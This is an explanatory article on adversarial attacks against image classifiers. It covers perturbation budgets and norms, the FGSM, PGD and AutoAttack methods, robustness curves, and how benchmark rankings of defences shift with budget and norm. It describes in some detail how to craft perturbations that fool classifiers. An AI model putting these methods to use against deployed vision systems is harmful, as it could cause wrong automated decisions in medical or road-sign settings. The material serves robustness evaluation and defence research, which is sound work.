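# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: perturbation size, uncertainty-based detection and automated decisions

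## Adversarial images, perturbation budgets and the meanings of a strong attack

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as digits, animals or road signs. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They make few mistakes on ordinary photographs but can make many on pictures altered to fool them. An adversarial image is a picture that the classifier labelled correctly until an attacker changed its pixel values slightly, often too little for a person to notice.

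Adversarial attacks are older than modern neural networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its terminology for attacks on machine learning, traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. Image classifiers became the main test case after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a well-known network had recognised and made barely visible changes that caused it to label them all "ostrich". Researchers have since fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with stickers. Where a classifier's output directly triggers an action, it matters how quickly accuracy falls as the attacker's changes grow, and whether the classifier's uncertainty can reveal the attack. The answers depend a good deal on the definitions of a small change and a strong attack.

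A classifier takes an image x, a list of n numbers between 0 and 1 (three per pixel in a colour picture), and returns a score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. Networks usually convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the probability of the chosen class is the network's confidence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial image x′ as a valid image within distance ε of x whose highest score belongs to a class other than the correct one. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make.

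### Measuring the change

A budget means nothing until one says how to measure distance. Write δ = x′ − x for the change. Four measures, or norms, are in common use:

- ℓ∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any one pixel value
- ℓ2 = √(Σ δᵢ²), the Euclidean length of the change
- ℓ1 = Σ |δᵢ|, the sum of the absolute changes
- ℓ0, the number of values that change at all

The norm used to measure a perturbation determines which changes an attacker can make. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget of ten can change up to ten of the image's values by any amount, while one with an ℓ∞ budget can change every value, but only slightly.

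Most of the experiments use ℓ∞. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by up to eight levels. That is the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes. The usual budget is 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs that networks commonly process at 224×224.

A budget of 4/255 on a 224×224 colour image allows a larger ℓ2 change than 8/255 on a 32×32 one, although it allows half as much change per value. If all n values move by the full ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√n. The 32×32 image has 3,072 values, so 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74. The 224×224 image has 150,528 values, so 4/255 allows up to about 6.1, three and a half times as much.

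An ℓ2 budget also can't be read as an ℓ∞ budget. Croce and Hein test CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which can move every value by a little over two levels if spread evenly, or a single value by half its range if concentrated there. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows that half-range change to every value at once. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can recover from that. If the norm isn't given, "ε = 0.5" could therefore describe a faint disturbance or the complete destruction of the image.

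None of these norms matches human perception or a real attacker's constraints very well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the setting "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that it is precise enough to test and that a classifier that fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### How an attacker searches

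There are far too many permitted changes to try them all, so attackers usually choose one using the loss L(θ, x, y). Training lowers this number by adjusting the network's weights θ, and it is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability for the image x. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss, and how steeply.

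Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Suppose that the loss is roughly a straight line near x. Then changing the image by δ adds about Σ δᵢgᵢ to the loss, where gᵢ is the gradient for value i. Under an ℓ∞ budget each value can move by ε independently of the others, so the best choice is to move every one by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

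x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up across the image. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, where ε is the size of the change to each input. For a 224×224 colour image and ε = 4/255, the shift is about 2,360 times the average weight magnitude, although no colour value changes by more than 4 on the 0–255 scale.

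FGSM finds the worst change exactly for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, but only approximates it for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The strict form of their explanation therefore looks wrong, even though the attack it inspired often works. The non-linearity is also a reason to distrust a single step, because the gradient at the start of the step may poorly predict the loss at the end.

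Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from x plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

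In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection that pulls the image back within the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that. Some classifiers add randomness to their inputs or weights, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker tries to increase the loss of the average prediction instead. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to networks with random weights.

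Minimum-norm attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change to each image that causes a misclassification. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) are the best known.

PGD can fail for dull numerical reasons. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero and the attacker has nothing to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without altering a single label. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases without any tuning by hand. It runs four attacks in turn:

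- a version of PGD that sets its own step size
- the same search with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, aimed at nine wrong classes one after another
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

An image counts as broken if any one of the four attacks in AutoAttack succeeds. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published models without random components, and accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model. The gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then used AutoAttack to build a public ranking of models in *RobustBench*, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

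### Training on attacked images

The most durable defence uses the attack as teaching material. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, one looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attack: find the worst permitted change to each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces, with their correct labels.

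The success of adversarial training depends on how well one solves the inner problem. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for it on the MNIST handwritten digits and cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, a network trained this way fits the narrow range of images that FGSM generates and shows no resistance to PGD.

Training with PGD worked better. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly labelled 87.3% of unattacked test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The 45.8% is its robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The attack success rate was about 48%, the share of correctly classified images that PGD turned into errors. AutoAttack later lowered the measured robust accuracy to 44.0%. For a large network, nobody can be sure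 of finding the worst perturbation within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

The defence reduces accuracy on unattacked images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 50–84% accuracy on these images for robust ImageNet models, compared with 93.6% for its undefended reference model. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the robust models' accuracy is 26–64%. On CIFAR-10, robust models are 27–64% accurate under attack at 8/255.

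### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD need the network's weights to compute gradients. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish three kinds of black-box attack. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits images and sees the probabilities the model assigns. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, creates adversarial images that fool it, and hopes they also fool the target.

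At the same perturbation budget, an attack is much stronger when the attacker has access to the network's gradients. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD at 8/255. The network classified 50.0% of images correctly when the attack used its own gradients. Its accuracy was 64.2% on images made using an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on images made using a copy without adversarial training, barely below its accuracy on unattacked images.

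Carlini and colleagues justify assuming the worst case with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Black-box attacks are also quite practical, since recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

Black-box attacks also serve as a check on white-box ones, because an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, the gradient-based attack FAB caused no new errors, while the gradient-free Square Attack cut accuracy from 79% to 20%. Such a result is a sign of gradient masking, in which adversarial images exist nearby but the gradients do not lead the attack to them.

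### Four meanings of "strong"

Authors use "strong attack" in at least four senses, and an attack can be strong in one sense but weak in another. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it to refer to the perturbation budget, and so describes PGD at 16/255 as double the capacity of a defence built for 8/255. Dong and colleagues define attack strength as the number of iterations or queries, which reflects how thorough the search is. When NIST asks for strong adaptive attacks, it means attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Mądry and colleagues call an adversarial example strong if it fools the model with high confidence after only a small change.

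An attack with a large budget is still weak if it doesn't search for changes that fool the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes found by a search, about one sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%. FGSM searches for only one step, and raising its budget can add little. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an ImageNet experiment in which the classifier's error rate under FGSM stayed between 63% and 69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 levels.

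At a fixed perturbation budget, an attack's success can depend on how well it searches. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 against the first component of AutoAttack, but 0.0% against the second.

Even a thorough search may fall short if the attacker ignores how the defence works. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and merges them by a special ranking rule. AutoAttack at 8/255 left it with 61.8% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues then kept the budget and adapted the attack, with these results on 100 test images:

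| Attack at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| the same, on a copy that replaces the ranking rule with a plain average | 32.6% |
| also averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% |
| also more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

AutoAttack had white-box access throughout, so having access to the weights is different from designing an attack around the defence's weak point. The first version of the same evaluation also shows how easily different meanings of a strong attack can be confused. A bug reset the perturbation budget at each stage of the attack, which allowed changes ten times too large. Part of the attack's apparent success came from the size of these changes rather than its design, and the figures had to be withdrawn.

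*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised defence without adversarial training, well above the range in *VanillaBench*. The evaluation used AutoAttack's version for random models and averaged 20 gradients at each step. Zhang and colleagues needed up to 100 against the defence they attacked, and averaging alone did not break it. The new result is therefore evidence that the defence resists a good general-purpose attack, but rather weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who has studied it.

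How well an attack searches does not determine how confident the resulting misclassification will be. FGSM is among the crudest search methods, and Carlini and colleagues remark that nobody intended it as a strong attack. Yet an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Minimum-norm attacks search more carefully but tend to produce less confident errors, because they stop at the point where the label flips and the wrong class has only just overtaken the right one. Croce and Hein leave FAB, a minimum-norm attack, out of their tests on randomised classifiers because a slight variation in the classifier is likely to undo such a marginal change of label.

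Whether minimum-norm attacks are easy to catch depends on what the detector measures. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and trained a simple detector on the spatial frequencies of the images or of the network's internal responses to them. AutoAttack (at 8/255), DeepFool and C&W all fooled the network every time. The detector missed only 0–7% of the AutoAttack images but 41–55% of the DeepFool and C&W images, which is about as many as random guessing would miss. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at this budget is "unrealistically strong". That is a fair complaint about the budget, but AutoAttack was weak here in the sense of knowledge, because it does not try to evade a detector.

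## Robust accuracy as a curve over perturbation size

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. Accuracy at a single budget does not show how it declines, since a classifier with 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 might have 80% at 4/255, or only 50%. Under a perfect attack, accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because an attacker who may change every pixel value by eight levels may also change them by only four. But accuracy can fall early or late, and gradually or suddenly.

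For each test image, let d be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong label, measured in the chosen norm. If the classifier already mislabels the unattacked image, d is 0. The curve is then

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d > ε

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, each correctly classified image stops counting as correct once ε reaches that image's d, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it.

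Suppose models A and B both label the same five pictures correctly. The smallest perturbations that make model A mislabel them have sizes 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12, in 255ths of the pixel range. For model B, the sizes are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

| Budget (in 255ths) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 40% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

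At a perturbation size of 4/255, B has a robust accuracy of 80% and A has 60%, but at 8/255 B drops to 0% while A still has 40%. Two researchers who test at different sizes can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which model is more robust.

One way to settle the matter is to compare the areas under the two curves. An image counts as correct at every budget below its d, so it contributes a strip of length d and height 1/N to the area, where N is the number of images. Adding up the strips gives

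∫ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

which is the mean smallest perturbation. It comes to 6.2 for model A and 6.0 for model B, a narrow win for A. The median points the other way, at 5 for A and 6 for B. Carlini and colleagues recommend either the mean or the median as the most useful single number when an attack has no budget, but here the choice between them decides the winner. Model A owes its higher mean to two pictures that hold out until 9 and 12, which is worth something only if attackers can make changes that large.

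### Estimating the curve with minimum-norm attacks

For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest perturbation that changes the label has an exact formula. Let w be the weights and b the offset, so that the sign of the score w·x + b determines the label of image x. Moving every pixel value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|, and the label flips when this shift cancels the score. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation is therefore |w·x + b| / Σ|wᵢ|. Under ℓ2, the denominator is the Euclidean length of w instead.

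Deep networks have no such formula, so a minimum-norm attack has to search. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, adapt the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack to this purpose:

1. Treat the network as linear near the image, estimate the distance to the nearest wrong label, and use it as the starting radius.
2. Take a gradient step and pull the image back within the radius.
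3. If the network now mislabels the image, keep the change if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the radius towards it. If not, enlarge the radius.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments to the radius.

The attack returns one distance per image, and sorting these distances gives the whole curve. Ordinary PGD needs a separate run for each budget. Dong and colleagues instead used a binary search to find the lowest budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds on each image.

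Any curve obtained this way is only an upper bound on the true one, because an attack may miss the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose an attack on model A finds a change of 4 for the second picture, when 3 would have been enough. The measured curve would show 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 3, while the true figure is 60%. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial image exists within the budget, and such a proof covers only the test images it deals with.

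An attack can overestimate the smallest perturbation needed to fool a classifier but can't underestimate it, so attacks can be combined by keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. If one attack needs perturbations of 2 and 7 on two images and another needs 4 and 5, each averages 4.5, but keeping the smaller value for each image gives 2 and 5, an average of 3.5. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the best result for each image rather than the average of the best attack.

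The curve also makes it easier to catch faults in an attack, most of which a test at a single perturbation budget would miss. With an unlimited budget, the success rate must reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. If it levels off at 90%, something is wrong with the attack. The success rate should also never fall as the budget grows. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so a reported median smallest perturbation above 9 must be wrong, whatever the defence.

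### Proposals to report whole curves

Carlini and colleagues put the curve of success rate against budget on their checklist for defence papers in February 2019. The name "robustness curve" came later that year from Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, who objected that most analyses fixed both the norm and the budget somewhat arbitrarily. (They plot the share of images that fail, so their curves rise where the ones here fall.)

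In December 2019 Dong and colleagues published curves for 16 defences. Two of the CIFAR-10 models were adversarially trained at 8/255, one with the standard PGD method and the other with TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances accuracy on unattacked images against stability under attack. Under an iterative white-box attack, TRADES did better on both of the usual summary measures, with accuracy at 8/255 of 56.8% against 48.3% for standard PGD training, and a median smallest perturbation of 0.037 against 0.030. TRADES was still ahead at a budget of 0.05 but had fallen behind at 0.15. One could reasonably give this reversal little weight, because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the budget used in training.

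Another pair of models in the same tests is harder to dismiss, because their curves cross well inside the range of perturbation sizes that researchers care about. One model averages its predictions over random noise, and the other comes from a training method that provides guarantees at 2/255. The noisy model had the larger median perturbation (0.018 against 0.016) but lower accuracy at 8/255 (23.5% against 34.3%), so the curves must cross somewhere between about 4/255 and 8/255.

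Few authors looked for such crossings. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single perturbation budget, five for two or more, and another five for a wide range. Three of the papers with a wide range covered randomised smoothing, a method that yields a guaranteed radius for each image and so produces a curve without extra work.

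Risse and colleagues then tested published CIFAR-10 models at three budgets, all of them common in the literature. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results were:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

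Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. The table is good evidence that an ordinary choice of budget can reverse a ranking, but poor evidence about which method to use, because these were small four-layer networks, far weaker than the best current models. Adding a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every budget in one set and loses at every budget in the other.

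They also warn that researchers can tailor their methods to a fixed test budget. A training method can push decision boundaries just beyond the tested distance and score well without making the model much more robust in general. Two of their curves, for models trained on small greyscale images, bend close to the training budget, which could be a sign of this.

### Ranking thirty defences by their curves

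In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues tried to do without a reference budget. They estimated a robustness curve for each of 30 models built to resist attacks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images in all four norms.

The evaluation began with seven minimum-norm attack algorithms, though not every algorithm works in every norm. Most could start from several random points, and all could target any of the nine most likely wrong classes. The attack frontier is the curve produced by running all of these attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image. It is the lowest curve these attacks can produce, and so the tightest upper bound they can give on robust accuracy.

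Running the whole collection is expensive, so they looked for a cheaper selection that comes close. To measure closeness they used the Attack Optimality Index (AOI) from AttackBench, an earlier benchmark for comparing attacks. Picture a rectangle as high as the model's ordinary accuracy and as wide as the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The better an attack is, the more of this rectangle lies above its curve. The index divides the area above the attack's curve by the area above the frontier:

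AOI = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the frontier)

where ε₀ is the width of the rectangle. Take model A again, and suppose that the frontier has found its true smallest perturbations. The rectangle has an area of 12, and the area under the frontier is 6.2. An attack that found perturbations of 2, 4, 5, 11 and 12 would leave an area of 6.8, so its index would be 5.2/5.8, or about 90%.

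Scionis and colleagues measured computation in queries, where a query is one pass through the network, either forwards for the scores or backwards for the gradient. They built an ensemble of attacks from scratch by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack raised the average index most per added query. They saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later.

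They chose the ensembles using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries, the average index on those 13 was 98.9% for ℓ1 and 99.6% for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. This equalled or beat AutoAttack's index on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Because this introduces some error and most of the differences under ℓ∞ are smaller than half a percentage point, the ℓ∞ result is closer to a tie than the count of models suggests.

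At the usual single budgets, the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 unseen models under ℓ2, 10 under ℓ1 and 5 under ℓ∞. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model that kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 3, but only 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack gave a loose upper bound on this model's robust accuracy, since almost a quarter of the apparent robustness came from failing to find the right perturbation.

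To compare the models, Scionis and colleagues built a second frontier, the defence frontier, which describes an imaginary model that is as hard to fool on each image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under this frontier. If the lists for models A and B have the five pictures in the same order, the frontier has perturbations of 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12, with a mean of 7.2. Model A scores 6.2/7.2, or 86%, and model B scores 83%.

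The index has the same denominator for every model in the pool, so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by the mean smallest perturbation, which Carlini and colleagues had already recommended in 2019. The index adds a scale. The best CIFAR-10 model reaches 87.7% under ℓ∞, so some other model in the pool must be harder to fool on at least some of the images.

The index is also a mean, so it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the most resistant image fails, even if no realistic attacker could make changes that large. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area cannot show whether a model is better against small changes or large ones. They advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purposes.

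#### How much the rankings move

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets, the order changed a good deal. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of these moves are probably noise, because with 1,000 images an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and several models are closer together than that. But noise can hardly explain the biggest reversals. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model led another by 71.1% to 58.9%, but it fell behind at larger budgets.

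Changing the norm reorders the models even more. These are the places of five CIFAR-10 models among the 20, ranked by the Defense Optimality Index:

| Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
| ℓ2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| ℓ1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| ℓ0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |

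Even the model trained on three norms ranks only 15th under ℓ∞, partly because 12 of the 20 models were trained on ℓ∞ alone. One of those 12 ranks last under every norm because it was designed with an option to reject images, which the test did not let it use. On ImageNet, where all ten models were trained on ℓ∞, the rankings are much more similar across norms, and the same three models are in or near the top three under each.

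The geometry of decision boundaries explains why curves measured in different norms can disagree. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. The amount depends on the classifier's weights, so two linear classifiers can have curves that cross in one norm but not in another, as Risse and colleagues point out. With curved decision boundaries, even the shape can change. Göpfert and colleagues construct a set of points that all lie at the same ℓ2 distance from a parabola. Accuracy on these points collapses at a single perturbation size under ℓ2 but falls in steps under ℓ∞.

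#### Limits of the method

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on the pool. A new attack can lower the curves, and a new model can raise the defence frontier, which reduces every other model's score. They have released a fixed pool to keep results comparable. Building the attack frontier also takes a lot of computation in advance, which the query limits don't cover. Because every attack in the pool uses gradients, the method can't fairly assess defences that mask their gradients or contain non-differentiable steps.

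They propose discarding a new model without running more queries if its curve at 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve at 12,000, since more queries can only lower a model's curve. This settles the models' order within the benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust. Both curves are upper bounds, and an attack designed for the established model might lower its curve much further.

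### The case for a single budget

RobustBench, the public ranking that AutoAttack made possible, uses one perturbation budget for each dataset and norm. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The current leaders in the lists maintained by Croce and colleagues are as follows.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
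| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The top entry on RobustBench's main list, which covers CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, is a large 2024 network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues, with 44.0% robust accuracy, is now 79th. The lists are incomplete. The main one includes nothing newer than 2024, and *VanillaBench* reports up to 64% for ImageNet at the same budget.

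Even when all models are tested at the same perturbation size, weak attacks can distort a ranking by overstating robust accuracy. The model in second place on the main list would have been first with its 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack that approximates the gradient of one unusual component reduced this to 73.1%. A different network with the same component would have led the CIFAR-100 list with 44.8%, but a similar attack reduced this to 42.3%. Another CIFAR-10 model dropped from 71.3% to 64.2%, which put it in sixteenth place instead of fourth.

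The main argument for a single budget is that it makes results comparable. The field has produced more than 3,000 papers, and it is often unclear which defences work. Croce and colleagues grant that attacks tailored to each defence have been very useful, but such attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. They prefer to run the same attack on every model, and they admit only models that have usable gradients and make predictions without using randomness or solving an optimisation problem. A fixed budget is also fair to the people who build defences. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits that the defence's developers stated, so an attack at 16/255 does not break a model designed for 8/255.

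Computation is a weaker reason not to report the full curve than it used to be. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has fooled the model, so it needs only about 200 queries per image for a model with no resistance and up to about 7,600 for a robust one. Repeating this at ten perturbation sizes takes many queries, but a minimum-norm ensemble produces the entire curve with 4,000 per image, fewer than AutoAttack needs at a single size for most of the stronger models.

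The best evidence for ranking models at a single budget comes from Scionis and colleagues, who report just one pair of models whose order under ℓ∞ reverses only beyond the reference budget. In that pair, from ImageNet, one model leads by 54% to 45% at 4/255 but falls behind at larger perturbations. If such cases are rare, a ranking at the usual ℓ∞ budget will seldom mislead.

The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ℓ∞ index ranks only third at a perturbation size of 8/255, where its accuracy under AutoAttack is 66.5% and two other models reach 67.8%. It is also less accurate than both on unattacked images, at about 89% compared with 92% in RobustBench's figures. Since the area under its curve is still larger than theirs, its accuracy must exceed theirs at some perturbation sizes, almost certainly beyond 8/255.

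Accuracy at the standard budget summarises robustness tolerably well for ℓ∞, the norm that most of these models were trained on, but badly for ℓ2. When the 20 CIFAR-10 models are ranked by the ℓ∞ index instead of by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, no model moves more than two places. On ImageNet, one model drops from first to fourth and the others move by one place at most. Under ℓ2, the CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ1 rises from 14th at the standard budget to third by the index, and the model trained on three norms rises from 16th to seventh.

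Even when the whole curve is reported, someone still has to decide which perturbations count as small. Risse and colleagues say this decision matters most when curves cross, because the choice of model then depends on which part of the curve is relevant. In the five-picture example, an operator who is confident that attackers can't exceed 4/255 should choose model B, even though model A has the larger area. If changes of 8/255 are possible, model B is useless, while model A still gets two of the five pictures right.

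## What happens at larger perturbations

Attack success rises with perturbation size, at a pace that depends on how far the test images are from the nearest wrong label. If all these distances are tiny, the success rate jumps to nearly 100% and then levels off, but it climbs gradually if the distances vary widely.

### Undefended networks and saturation

Very small perturbations are enough to fool ordinary networks. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) adapted two ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 and found that both lost their robust accuracy at around 3/255. Averaging the scores of ten separately trained networks helped a little, but robust accuracy fell to about 0% at 8/255.

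An experiment that starts at 2/255 can therefore miss most of the rise. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran seven attacks on seven networks, using tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. Four of the networks were convolutional, which means that they build up their view of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other three were transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The black-box attacks used images made to fool a different network of the same family. As the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the average success rates stayed within narrow ranges:

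| Networks | White-box success | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.1–94.1% | 75.5–79.0% |
| Transformers | 99.5–100% | 91.4–92.8% |

Curl and colleagues also measured how attack success correlated with the ℓ2 size of the perturbation and with two measures of image quality. No correlation was stronger than 0.17, and they conclude that success is "decoupled" from perturbation size.

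Saturation is a simpler explanation for the white-box figures. If a budget of 2/255 already fools a transformer 99.5% of the time, raising it to 32/255 can add at most half a percentage point. A correlation measured only on this flat part of the curve doesn't show how the success rate changes at smaller budgets. Budgets of 0.25/255 or 0.5/255 would probably have shown the rise, since an attacker with a budget of zero can't change the image.

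The black-box figures for convolutional networks need another explanation, because they could still have risen by more than 20 percentage points. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet without further training on the medical images. They also counted every wrong label after an attack as a success, even if the network would have mislabelled the image without the attack. Three of the four collections have five to nine classes, so random guessing on them would be wrong 80–89% of the time.

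The results of the individual attacks also suggest that most of the black-box errors were there before the attacks. Six methods, from one-step FGSM to much more elaborate searches, all had average black-box success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. Such close agreement would be odd if the attacks were causing most of the errors. Curl and colleagues give no accuracy for unattacked images, so there is no way to subtract the existing errors. The flat black-box curves are therefore poor evidence that perturbation size doesn't matter, and the same errors probably inflate the white-box figures too.

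Black-box success can stay flat as the perturbation budget grows because an attacker without access to the gradients has trouble finding the harmful changes. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, found that adversarially trained networks did not collapse even at much larger budgets. Only one attack, TREMBA, rose past 30% success at extremely large budgets. White-box attacks on such networks gain steadily from a larger budget, so the harmful changes exist.

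### Why random noise rarely does the same damage

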